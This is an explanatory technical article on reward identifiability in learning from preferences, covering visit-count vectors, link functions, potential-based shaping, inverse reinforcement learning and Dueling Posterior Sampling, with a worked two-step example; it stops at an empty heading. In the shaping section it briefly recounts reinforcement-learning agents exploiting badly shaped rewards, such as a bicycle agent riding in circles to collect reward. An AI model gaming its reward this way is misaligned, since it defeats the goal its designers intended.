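# Reward identifiability in learning from preferences: which parts of a reward never change the optimal policy

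## Rewards as vectors, policies as visit counts

Reward learning is the branch of reinforcement learning in which a system infers its objective from human judgments. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They fitted a neural network reward function to the answers while training the agent to maximise it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to produce a backflip in simulation.

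A reward function that fits a set of preference comparisons is never the only one that does, even when the feedback is unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this partial identifiability. It is often harmless, because the reward functions that fit lead to the same behaviour. Once the reward is written as a vector, working out when it is harmless is largely a matter of linear algebra.

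### Decision processes and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Some processes have a horizon, a fixed number of steps after which the episode ends. Others run forever and use a discount γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps after the start is multiplied by γ^t, which keeps the total finite. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and its return is the total reward along it, discounted if the process uses a discount.

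A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. With a finite horizon, these probabilities may also depend on the time step. The policy and the environment can both be random, so the same policy can produce different trajectories. Its expected return is the average return over those trajectories. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and several policies may be optimal.

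The two-step example is a process small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in state s0, where action a leads to state L and action b leads to state R. In L and in R it chooses between actions c and d, and then the episode ends. Transitions are deterministic and rewards are not discounted. There are six state-action pairs, so a reward function is a list of six numbers, in the order (s0,a), (s0,b), (L,c), (L,d), (R,c), (R,d). Let the true reward be r = (2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 0).

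### Return as an inner product

The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. We can also compute it by counting how often the trajectory visits each state-action pair, multiplying each count by that pair's reward, and adding the products. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) represents a trajectory τ this way, as a vector x(τ) of visit counts with one entry per state-action pair. Its return is then the inner product r · x(τ), where r is the vector of rewards. The two-step example has four possible trajectories.

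| Trajectory | (s0,a) | (s0,b) | (L,c) | (L,d) | (R,c) | (R,d) | Return under r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| a-d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| b-c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| b-d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The best plan is to take a and then d.

Policies work the same way. Taking expectations on both sides, and writing x(π) for the expected visit counts of a policy π and J(π) for its expected return, gives

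J(π) = r · x(π).

Suppose a policy chooses between a and b with equal probability, does the same between c and d in L, and always takes c in R. Its expected visit counts are (½, ½, ¼, ¼, ½, 0), and its expected return is 1 + 0 + ¼ + ¾ + 2 + 0 = 4. In a discounted process, a visit at step t counts as γ^t, and nothing else changes. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) uses this form, with the counts scaled to sum to one. The scaled counts are usually called the occupancy measure in that literature.

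*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that expected return is a nonlinear function of the policy but a linear function of the visit counts. In the two-step example, if the policy takes a with probability p and then c in L with probability q, the expected count for (L,c) is the product pq. When the problem is written in terms of counts, these products disappear and the constraints are linear, because they only require that the agent leave each state as often as it enters it and that no count be negative. Here the counts for (s0,a) and (s0,b) must sum to 1, the two counts in L must sum to the count for (s0,a), and the two in R must sum to the count for (s0,b).

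Vectors that satisfy conditions like these form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this for the discounted case. In the two-step example, the corners are the four rows of the table. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, so we can find the best policy, even among randomised ones, by comparing 3, 5, 4 and 0.

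Replacing a policy with its visit counts loses nothing that could affect the return. Given any vector that satisfies the conditions, dividing each pair's count by the total count for its state recovers a policy. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this formula for a finite horizon. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the occupancy measure, rather than the policy, as the primary solution of the decision problem. However, different policies can have the same counts. The two-step example has eight deterministic policies, since each of three states offers two actions, but only four distinct count vectors. A policy that starts with a never reaches R, so the action it would take there doesn't affect the counts.

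Adding 10 to every entry of r gives (12, 10, 11, 13, 14, 10). The four returns become 23, 25, 24 and 20. Each rises by 20 because every trajectory contains two steps, and the coin-tossing policy's expected return rises from 4 to 24 for the same reason. The gaps between the trajectories' returns stay the same, so their order does too, and the better action in each of the three states is unchanged.

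Whether a change to the reward preserves the optimal policy depends on the transition dynamics as well as on the reward values. If action a had instead paid 5 and ended the episode immediately, it would beat b-c by 5 to 4 under the original reward. With 10 added to the reward at each step, it would lose by 15 to 24, because the longer trajectory collects the extra 10 twice.

### From returns to preferences

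A learner working from comparisons sees no returns. It sees which of two trajectories a person preferred, and people are not perfectly consistent. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring one trajectory depends on how much better its return is. Novoseller and colleagues write the probability that a person prefers τ₂ to τ₁ as

P(τ₂ preferred to τ₁) = ½ + g( r · x(τ₂) − r · x(τ₁) ),

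where g, the link function, never decreases and satisfies g(−z) = −g(z). The symmetry makes the probabilities of the two possible answers sum to one and turns a tie into a coin toss.

They list three link functions. The linear link sets g(z) = cz for a positive constant c and is valid only while cz stays between −½ and ½; their own regret analysis assumes this link. The logistic link sets the probability to 1/(1 + exp(−z/c)), where c is now a temperature that controls how noisy the answers are. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate competitors from paired contests. Under the noiseless link, the person always picks the trajectory with the higher return. For the two-step example, with c = 0.1 in the linear link and a temperature of 1 in the logistic link, the probabilities are as follows.

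| Comparison | Difference in return | Linear | Logistic | Noiseless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-d over b-c | 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1 |
| a-d over a-c | 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1 |
| a-c over b-d | 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 |
| a-d over b-d | 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 |

Christiano and colleagues applied the logistic form to the summed rewards of each clip. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human raters keep making some mistakes however large the difference becomes. This assumption lowers the probability for a difference of 5 from 0.99 to about 0.94, but the probability is still a function of the difference.

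Noise in the answers helps the learner recover the size of a difference in return. Because the logistic curve is strictly increasing, two comparisons with the same preference probability must have the same difference in return. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves this as a lemma for a known, nonzero scale factor. With enough answers, the learner can therefore work backwards from 0.73 to a difference of 1. The noiseless column contains only ones, so the learner cannot recover the size of a difference from it. Skalse and colleagues make the same observation but warn that the extra information depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed shape and on unlimited data.

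Under all of these links, the probability depends on the reward only through r · (x(τ₂) − x(τ₁)). If adding a vector v to r doesn't change this inner product for any pair of trajectories that people compare, the distribution of the feedback doesn't change either, and v is an unidentified direction. The vector with 10 in every entry is one, because every trajectory in the two-step example has two steps, so each gains 20 and the gain cancels in every difference.

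### Identifiability and estimation error

A direction is unidentified if the learner could not determine the reward along it even from the full probability distribution of the observations. This is stronger than saying that the learner has not determined it yet. The distinction comes from econometrics. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) separated such limits from the errors that come from finite samples.

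His opening example is a market in which an economist observes only price and quantity, while demand and supply both shift at random. A prankster adds two thirds of the true demand equation to one third of the true supply equation and presents the result as the demand equation. It has the right form and fits every observation, so no amount of data can expose the fraud through statistical analysis. In another of his examples, demand depends on this year's income and last year's, and the data determine the ratio of the two income effects but not the effect of price. This is partial identifiability. Comparisons similarly determine some combinations of a reward vector's entries and leave others free.

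Suppose people in the two-step example compare a-d with b-c and answer according to the logistic link. The true difference in return is 1, and the standard error of the learner's estimate falls from about 0.23 after 100 answers to about 0.02 after 10,000. More answers reduce this estimation error, but not the learner's uncertainty about whether every reward is 10 higher, because people would choose a-d 73% of the time under both r and the shifted reward. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by convention, normalising the learned rewards to have zero mean and constant standard deviation. They noted that the position of the rewards is "underdetermined by our learning problem".

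The unidentified directions also depend on which trajectories people compare. For the Bradley-Terry model, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defines identifiability using a graph that links two items whenever someone has compared them. If the graph is connected, the data determine the items' scores up to a constant added to all of them, and a convention such as requiring the scores to sum to zero fixes that constant. For reward models, *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

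Suppose people compare a-c with a-d, and b-c with b-d, but never compare a trajectory through L with one through R. The graph then has two disconnected pieces. Adding 2 to the reward for (s0,b) raises the return of b-c to 6 and that of b-d to 2. The best trajectory switches from a-d to b-c, but the difference within each pair is unchanged. The feedback is therefore unchanged too, and the learner could not detect the switch even with unlimited comparisons of these two kinds.

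So an unidentified direction may be harmless, as with the shift of 10, or it may change which policy is optimal. Skalse and colleagues give a general test. Let f(R) be the distribution of feedback that a reward function R produces, and let g(R) be whatever one wants to compute from R, such as its set of optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g.

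All of this assumes a given link function. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people whose answers reflect a mixture of reward, attention and default leanings. If the defaults can differ freely from pair to pair, any candidate reward vector can reproduce the data exactly when combined with some set of defaults. The likelihood, which measures how well each explanation fits the data, is then the same for all these alternatives, and a Bayesian prior, a larger model or more answers of the same kind will not recover the reward. The ambiguity in the two-step example is much smaller because the modeller assumes that only differences in return affect the answers.

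### Three kinds of harmless change

A change to r can leave the optimal policy alone for quite different reasons, and it is easy to run them together.

Adding 10 to every entry of a reward vector never changes the optimal policy. More generally, a vector v is an irrelevant dimension if v · x(π) has the same value for every policy π. Adding any multiple of v to any reward then changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Equivalently, v is irrelevant if it is orthogonal to the difference between the expected visit counts of any two policies. Those differences span the relevant subspace. Any linear combination of irrelevant dimensions is also irrelevant, so they form a subspace too, and every reward vector is the sum of a part in each subspace. Potential shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one, also changes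 the reward only along irrelevant dimensions.

Doubling the reward also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It turns the returns 3, 5, 4 and 0 into 6, 10, 8 and 0, which keeps their order and widens the gaps. Doubling r means adding r to itself, and r is not an irrelevant dimension, since it separates the good trajectories from the bad ones. Adding r to a different reward can change the best policy. For example, under (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) the best trajectory is b-d, but adding r makes the returns 3, 5, 4 and 1, so the best trajectory becomes a-d. Multiplying r by −1 turns the best trajectory into the worst. The positive multiples of r form a ray, and the vector has no "scale component" that a learner could project away.

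Under a logistic link with known temperature, doubling r raises the probability of preferring a-d to b-c from 0.73 to 0.88, so the preference data identify the scale of r even though scale does not affect the optimal policy. If the temperature is unknown or the answers are noiseless, the data cannot identify the scale. Christiano and colleagues normalised the reward by subtracting its mean, which shifts it along an irrelevant dimension when episodes have equal length, and by fixing its standard deviation, which rescales it.

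The best trajectory's lead over the others also leaves some slack in the rewards. The trajectory a-d beats b-c by 1, a-c by 2 and b-d by 5. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) calls such a shortfall from the best a suboptimality gap, which is zero exactly when the visit counts are optimal. Raising the reward for (R,c) from 4 to 4.9 changes the return of b-c and how people would answer, but a-d remains the best choice. Raising it to 5.1 makes b-c the best choice. Slack therefore differs from an irrelevant dimension, along which a step of any length leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The slack is also uneven, since the reward for (R,c) can rise only by less than 1 before the best choice changes but can fall without limit.

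Skalse and colleagues characterise all the rewards that share the optimal policies of a given one, and their condition is one-sided in this way. A new reward qualifies if one can assign each state a value such that, for each action, the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state never exceeds the value of the current state, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The inequalities leave room to change the rewards of the other actions. The condition is slightly stricter than keeping a-d as the best trajectory, because the best action must also stay the same in R, a state that the best policy never enters. Raising (R,d) from 0 to 4.5 leaves a-d as the best trajectory but makes d better than c in R.

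Slack is the least useful of these to a learner that is still gathering data, because its size depends on the true reward, which the learner does not know. A different reward on the same states and actions might have a margin of 0.01 or none. The irrelevant dimensions depend only on the transition dynamics and the starting state, so anyone who knows those can compute the dimensions before asking for any comparisons.

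## Shaping and the first proofs that many rewards share one policy, 1999 to 2000

Harmless reward changes matter in practice because designers often alter a reward to help an agent learn faster. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may take a long time to reach it by chance, so designers add small rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can backfire. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

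Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four states in a row with a goal at the end. The move into the goal has a reward of 100, and every other move has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so a round trip gives 1. Without discounting, the agent does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because a round trip then gives −2, as it did originally, and the agent no longer gains by going back and forth.

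### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for a transition from s to s′ the term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9. By the sufficiency half of the theorem, R and R + F have the same optimal policies for any potential, base reward R and transition dynamics.

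The proof is a telescoping sum. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the shaping terms add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

with t running from 0 to T − 1. The potential of each intermediate state enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Both entries carry the same power of γ, so they cancel. If the process runs forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount.

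Without discounting, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink as T grows. Klassen's version of the theorem therefore assumes that every policy eventually reaches one absorbing state, where no further reward is available, and gives that state potential zero. For the bicycle, this means subtracting 9 from every potential, which does not change the differences between them.

Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of every policy, measured from any state s, by exactly Φ(s). The gap between any two policies is therefore unchanged, so a policy that was nearly optimal before shaping is nearly optimal afterwards, by the same margin. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of lecture notes, traces the theorem to operations research, where Porteus proved something similar in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

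### What the necessity half claims

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) summarises the other half of the theorem as the claim that potential shaping is the only additive change that preserves the optimal policies under arbitrary transition dynamics. If F does not have the potential form, adding it changes the set of optimal policies for some base reward in some environment with the same states and actions. F may still leave that set unchanged in the environment at hand. The claim also doesn't cover changes that depend on the base reward, such as doubling it.

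In a fixed environment, adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every base reward only if every policy collects the same expected total from F. Suppose two policies collect different expected totals, and let the base reward be −F/2. Adding F turns the reward into F/2, so the policies that were best become the worst.

Some terms pass that test in one environment without being potential shaping. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and F adds 1 to the reward on arrival in X, subtracts 1 on arrival in Y, and is zero elsewhere. F doesn't change the expected return of any policy. Skalse and colleagues call such changes, which keep the expected reward of each state-action pair fixed, S′-redistribution. If the dynamics change so that the action always leads to X, F becomes a bonus of 1 for taking that action. F is unsafe under the 1999 theorem because the theorem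 allows for such changes in the dynamics.

Jenner and colleagues showed that the theorem holds with much less freedom in the dynamics than this. They assume that certain transitions are known to be impossible, such as moves through walls in a maze, and let the dynamics vary only over the rest. Potential shaping is still the only safe additive term if, whenever the agent could go from s to either of two states, one action allows the first transition and a different action allows the second. Without this condition, there might be no compatible environment in which the agent can control where it goes.

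Their proof uses conservative reward terms, for which any two infinite trajectories from the same state collect the same discounted total. The name comes from physics, where a conservative force does the same work along every path between two points. Such a reward term must be potential shaping. To see why, let −Φ(s) be the total that every trajectory from s collects. A trajectory whose first transition goes from s to s′ collects F(s, a, s′) immediately and −γΦ(s′) from then on, so −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′). Rearranging gives the shaping formula, F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

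### The rewards that explain one policy

A year after the shaping paper, Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner watches an expert who behaves optimally and tries to infer which reward the expert is maximising. Ng and Russell began by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal.

The derivation is short when the reward depends only on the state, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out how it starts. Number the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1 and Pₐ the matrix under another action a. The values V of the expert's policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal if, in every state, action 1 leads to an expected next value at least as high as any other action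 does. The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the expert takes, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry, for every other action a.

These inequalities are linear in R and have zero on the right-hand side. If two rewards satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The solutions therefore form a cone with its tip at the zero reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that all policies are optimal when the reward is zero everywhere, so the zero reward is consistent with any expert's behaviour, as is any constant reward. Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as a central difficulty and added a rule for choosing among the solutions, which favours rewards that heavily penalise a single departure from the expert's policy. The rule produces a usable answer, but its preference for large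 penalties comes from the designer and not from the expert's behaviour.

In the two-step example the rewards belong to state-action pairs, and the true reward is (2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 0). Suppose the learner knows the whole optimal policy, which takes a at the start, d in L and c in R. A reward vector explains this policy if it satisfies three inequalities:

- r(L,d) ≥ r(L,c)
- r(R,c) ≥ r(R,d)
- r(s0,a) + r(L,d) ≥ r(s0,b) + r(R,c)

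The true reward satisfies these inequalities as 3 ≥ 1, 4 ≥ 0 and 5 ≥ 4. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) also satisfies them, with equality in the first two. Under this vector, c and d are equally good in L, so an agent that maximises it may well choose a-c, which has a true return of 3 instead of 5. Unlike the ambiguity of potential shaping, the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found can therefore lead to a policy that is suboptimal under the true reward.

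Some vectors in the cone can be added to or subtracted from any reward without changing the optimal policy. If both v and −v explain the expert's policy, that policy is both the best and the worst under v, so all policies have the same expected return and v is an irrelevant dimension. In the two-step example, this happens when all three inequalities hold with equality. These are three independent equations in six unknowns, so their solutions form a three-dimensional subspace. For any other vector in the cone, the negative does not explain the expert's policy, so a learner may add the vector to the zero reward, for example, but may not subtract it.

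Noisy comparisons can rule out many of these explanations. For example, under the zero reward people would choose a-d over b-c half the time instead of 73% of the time. But adding any vector from the three-dimensional subspace to the true reward gives a reward that no number of comparisons can rule out.

### Flow equations and the count of dimensions

The same subspace appears in the equations for visit counts. In a discounted process with starting probabilities μ(s), the expected counts of any policy satisfy one flow equation for each state s:

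Σₐ x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′),

where the second sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The left side counts departures from s. The right side counts arrivals, either at the start of the episode or from another pair one step earlier, which accounts for the factor γ.

With S states and A actions, there are S equations in SA unknowns. Moving the second sum to the left puts them in the form Mx = μ, where M has one row per state. In the row for s, the entry for (s′,a′) is 1 − γP(s | s′,a′) if s′ = s and −γP(s | s′,a′) otherwise.

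Now multiply each row by −Φ(s) and add the rows together. The entry for the pair (s′,a′) becomes

γ Σₛ P(s | s′,a′)Φ(s) − Φ(s′).

This is the expected value of the shaping term when the agent takes action a′ in state s′. Every linear combination of the rows of the flow equations is the expected shaping from some potential, and every potential gives such a combination, so the row space is the set of all expected shaping vectors.

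Two policies in the same environment have the same μ, so M(x(π) − x(π′)) = 0, and the difference between their counts lies in the null space of M. This difference is orthogonal to every row of M, and therefore to every shaping vector, because shaping vectors are linear combinations of the rows. Shaping thus changes every policy's return by the same amount, which proves the sufficiency half of the shaping theorem a second time. That amount is −Σ μ(s)Φ(s), the same value the telescoping sum gives.

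The S rows are linearly independent. If a combination of them with coefficients Φ were zero, then Φ(s′) = γE[Φ(next state)] would hold for every state-action pair. At the state where Φ has the largest absolute value, the right side is at most γ times that value in size. Since γ is below 1, the largest absolute value must be zero, so every coefficient is zero. The row space therefore has dimension S, and the null space has dimension SA − S = S(A − 1).

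It remains to check that differences between policies fill the null space. Take a policy that chooses every action with positive probability, and suppose that every state can be reached. All its counts are then positive. Adding a small enough multiple of any null-space vector keeps them positive and still satisfies the flow equations, so the result is the count vector of another policy. Every direction in the null space is therefore a difference between two policies, up to scale. If every state can be reached, S of the SA directions are irrelevant and S(A − 1) are relevant. (The argument works for linear programmes in general, with other constraints in place of the flow equations.)

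If no policy can reach a state, the counts for its A actions are zero under every policy. Each of its A rewards can change freely, so the state adds A irrelevant directions instead of one. For example, a process with 10 states and 4 actions has 10 irrelevant directions and 30 relevant ones if every state is reachable. If two of the states are unreachable, there are 8 + 2 × 4 = 16 irrelevant directions and 24 relevant ones.

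This settles the converse for a single known environment. Every irrelevant dimension is an expected shaping vector plus arbitrary rewards in states that the agent cannot reach. The S′-redistribution in the earlier example is consistent with this because a vector with one reward per state-action pair contains only expected rewards, which the redistribution does not change.

### A bonus for going left

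The two-step example has no discounting, but its episodes always end after two steps, so we can set the potential at the end of the episode to zero and use the same equations with γ = 1. There are three states and three flow equations, and the rows of these equations give three independent irrelevant directions.

| Potential, zero elsewhere | (s0,a) | (s0,b) | (L,c) | (L,d) | (R,c) | (R,d) | Added to every return |
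|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(s0) = −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Φ(L) = 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Φ(R) = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Adding the vector (1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0) to the reward gives the agent 1 more for action a, which always leads to L, and 1 less for either action in L. These changes cancel on a-c and a-d, and neither applies to b-c or b-d. The four returns therefore stay at 3, 5, 4 and 0, and people answer every comparison of complete trajectories as before. The cancellation would fail if a sometimes led to R.

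Adding 10 to every entry is also potential shaping. The potential is −10 for each remaining step, so it is −20 at s0 and −10 in both L and R. The first step then adds −10 + 20 = 10, and the second adds 0 + 10 = 10.

Potentials can also tidy up a reward. Klassen suggests using the optimal value of each state as its potential, because the optimal value after shaping is then zero everywhere. The optimal values here are 5 at s0, 3 in L and 4 in R, and they turn the true reward into

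(0, −1, −2, 0, 0, −4).

Each optimal action now has a reward of zero, and every other action has a negative reward equal in size to the loss from taking it. The loss is 1 for starting with b, 2 for choosing c in L, and 4 for choosing d in R. These three numbers are enough to rank all policies and calculate the gap between any two, which matches the count S(A − 1) = 3.

### Fixed horizons

This count can be wrong when the horizon is fixed and all the steps share one reward function. The telescoping sum then leaves γᵀΦ(s_T), and the agent's choices may affect the final state s_T.

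Suppose an agent starts in state X, acts twice, and collects undiscounted rewards. Each action either keeps it in its current state (stay) or switches it between X and a second state, Y (move). If Y has a potential of 1 and X has a potential of 0, shaping adds 1 to the reward for moving from X to Y, subtracts 1 for moving back, and leaves the reward for staying unchanged. This shaping can change which plan is best, because stay-move and move-stay end in Y and gain 1, while stay-stay and move-move end in X and gain 0 in total.

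A vector v is still irrelevant if all four plans gain the same amount from it. Comparing stay-stay with stay-move gives v(X,stay) = v(X,move), and comparing move-stay with move-move gives v(Y,stay) = v(Y,move). Comparing the two pairs then shows that all four entries are equal. The only irrelevant direction is therefore a constant shift. In a discounted process that never ends, the same two states would have two irrelevant directions.

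If each step may have its own reward, the missing directions return. *Reward Shaping* starts from this case and gives each step t its own potential Φₜ. The last step subtracts its potential without adding another, so no potential remains at the end. The notes credit the extension to potentials that vary over time to Devlin and Kudenko (2012). For X and Y, there are now six rewards that the agent can collect, two for X at the first step and two each for X and Y at the second. They have three irrelevant directions, arranged exactly as in the two-step example. That example never loses these directions because each of its states can occur at only one step.

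Both descriptions have three relevant directions. A shared reward has four numbers and one irrelevant direction, while separate rewards have six numbers and three irrelevant directions. The extra irrelevant directions come from the extra freedom in writing the reward, and the agent faces the same choices in both cases.

### The Hessian of the optimal value, 2026

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for finite horizons and use it to describe what an expert's demonstrations can identify. Rewards are bounded and undiscounted, and they may differ from step to step. The transition dynamics and the distribution of starting states are fixed. States and actions may be continuous, which extends earlier work on finite processes.

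Their most important assumption is that the policy maximises expected return plus β times its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, with β greater than zero. Exactly one policy does this, up to events of probability zero, and with finitely many actions it takes each one with positive probability. In the two-step example, where the dynamics are deterministic, a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(return/β). With β = 1, the policy produces a-d 66% of the time, b-c 24%, a-c 9% and b-d about 0.4%.

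Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution over trajectories if and only if they differ by potential shaping plus a term that is zero on everything the policy visits. Since β is positive, the second term doesn't depend on which reward the policy optimises. In a finite process, it changes only the rewards of state-action pairs that no policy can reach. These two kinds of change are the irrelevant dimensions from the flow equations, with potentials that vary by step and are zero after the last one.

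The restatement in terms of the Hessian also assumes that the reward is linear in some parameters θ, so that the reward at step t is θ · φₜ(s,a) for bounded features φₜ. Let J*(θ) be the highest value of the entropy-regularised objective. Its Hessian H(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how J* curves. For a parameter direction ξ, the curvature is

ξᵀH(θ)ξ = (1/β) Σₜ E[Aₜ(ξ)²].

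Here Aₜ(ξ) is the advantage of the action taken at step t, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average in that state under the reward given by ξ. The expectation is over trajectories of the optimal policy for θ. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the curvature is zero exactly when no action the policy takes has an advantage over another. The unidentified parameter directions are therefore the kernel of H(θ), the vectors that the matrix maps to zero. Although H varies with θ, its kernel is the same for every θ.

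This is because every policy gains return at the same rate along an irrelevant dimension, so J* changes linearly. Along any other direction, some policies gain more than others, so the optimal policy shifts towards them and J* curves upwards.

With one parameter for each of the six rewards in the two-step example, H is 1/β times the covariance matrix of the visit counts. The direction (1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0) gives every trajectory a total of zero, so the variance and curvature along it are zero. Changing only the reward for (L,d) affects only trajectory a-d, which has probability 0.66. With β = 1, the curvature in that direction is the variance of whether a-d occurs, 0.66 × 0.34, or about 0.22. All four trajectories have positive probability, so the kernel of H contains exactly the vectors that give all four the same total, and its dimension is three.

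The conclusion requires entropy regularisation. Without it, the optimal value in the example is the maximum of the four returns. The trajectory a-d leads by 1, so for small changes the maximum is r(s0,a) + r(L,d), which is linear and has a Hessian of zero. All six directions would then be in the kernel, although only three are irrelevant. The other three correspond to the slack in Ng and Russell's inequalities. The noise in the expert's behaviour removes this slack by showing how much worse the other actions are, so the conclusion depends on experts making mistakes in the way the model assumes. It also requires a known β, because the policy depends on the reward only through its ratio to β.

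Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume in their main estimation results that H has no kernel. Under this assumption, the squared parameter error, weighted by the Hessian, falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The six-parameter version of the two-step example does not meet this condition. The example does meet it if the learner fixes the rewards for (s0,a), (L,d) and (R,c) at zero and estimates only the other three, whose true values after shaping are −1, −2 and −4.

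## Irrelevant dimensions in preference-based reinforcement learning, 2019

The term "irrelevant dimension" comes from a 2019 proof by Novoseller and colleagues for Dueling Posterior Sampling, an algorithm that learns a policy by running pairs of trajectories and asking a person which is better. They wanted to show that the algorithm's reward estimates converge to the true rewards, so that they could bound the return it loses while learning. The estimates cannot converge along some directions in reward space, such as adding a constant to every reward. Novoseller and colleagues argued that the algorithm does not need to learn the reward along these directions.

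### Two policies and one answer

The learner starts without knowing the transition dynamics or the rewards, and it keeps a probability distribution over each. In each round, it samples transition probabilities and a reward vector from these distributions and computes the optimal policy for them. It then samples again to get a second policy. It runs each policy for one episode of h steps, a person chooses the better trajectory, and the learner updates both distributions.

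This is posterior sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by Thompson. The learner runs each policy with the probability it currently assigns to that policy being optimal. It therefore tries many policies while uncertain and fewer as evidence builds up.

The dynamics are easy to learn because the learner sees every transition and can count how often each next state follows each state-action pair. The rewards are harder to learn because each answer gives only a single bit about two whole trajectories. The learner therefore faces the credit assignment problem of working out which steps were responsible for the answer.

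The regret analysis uses Bayesian linear regression for this step. Let x be the visit counts of the second trajectory minus those of the first, and let y be ½ if the person prefers the second trajectory and −½ otherwise. Under the linear link, the average value of y is c(r · x), so each answer is a noisy linear measurement of the reward vector. Novoseller and colleagues absorb the constant c into r. Summing over all the rounds so far, the learner computes

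M = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant of at least 1. The vector r̂ is its best estimate of the rewards. It draws reward vectors from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance β²M⁻¹, where β is a factor that grows very slowly with the number of rounds.

Suppose that in the first round of the two-step example the learner runs a-d and then b-c, and the person prefers a-d. Then x = (−1, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0) and y = −½. With λ = 1, the estimate becomes

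r̂ = (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0).

The regression has spread the credit evenly over the four state-action pairs that distinguish the trajectories. It has lowered the estimate for (R,c), whose true reward is 4, because (R,c) was part of the losing trajectory. Later comparisons between b-c and b-d would correct this. If the learner draws two policies that produce the same trajectory, x is zero and the answer doesn't change the estimates.

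The matrix M measures how much the comparisons have covered each direction. For a vector v of length one,

vᵀMv = λ + Σ (xᵢ · v)².

The sum grows only when a person compares two trajectories whose returns would differ if v were the reward. For example, suppose people in the two-step example compare a-d with a-c, b-c with b-d, and a-d with b-c, ten times each. With λ = 1, three of the six eigenvalues of M are 1, and the other three are 13.7, 21 and 48.3. After a thousand comparisons of each kind, the larger three have grown to 1,269, 2,001 and 4,733, while the first three stay at 1 however many comparisons people make.

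### Condition 22

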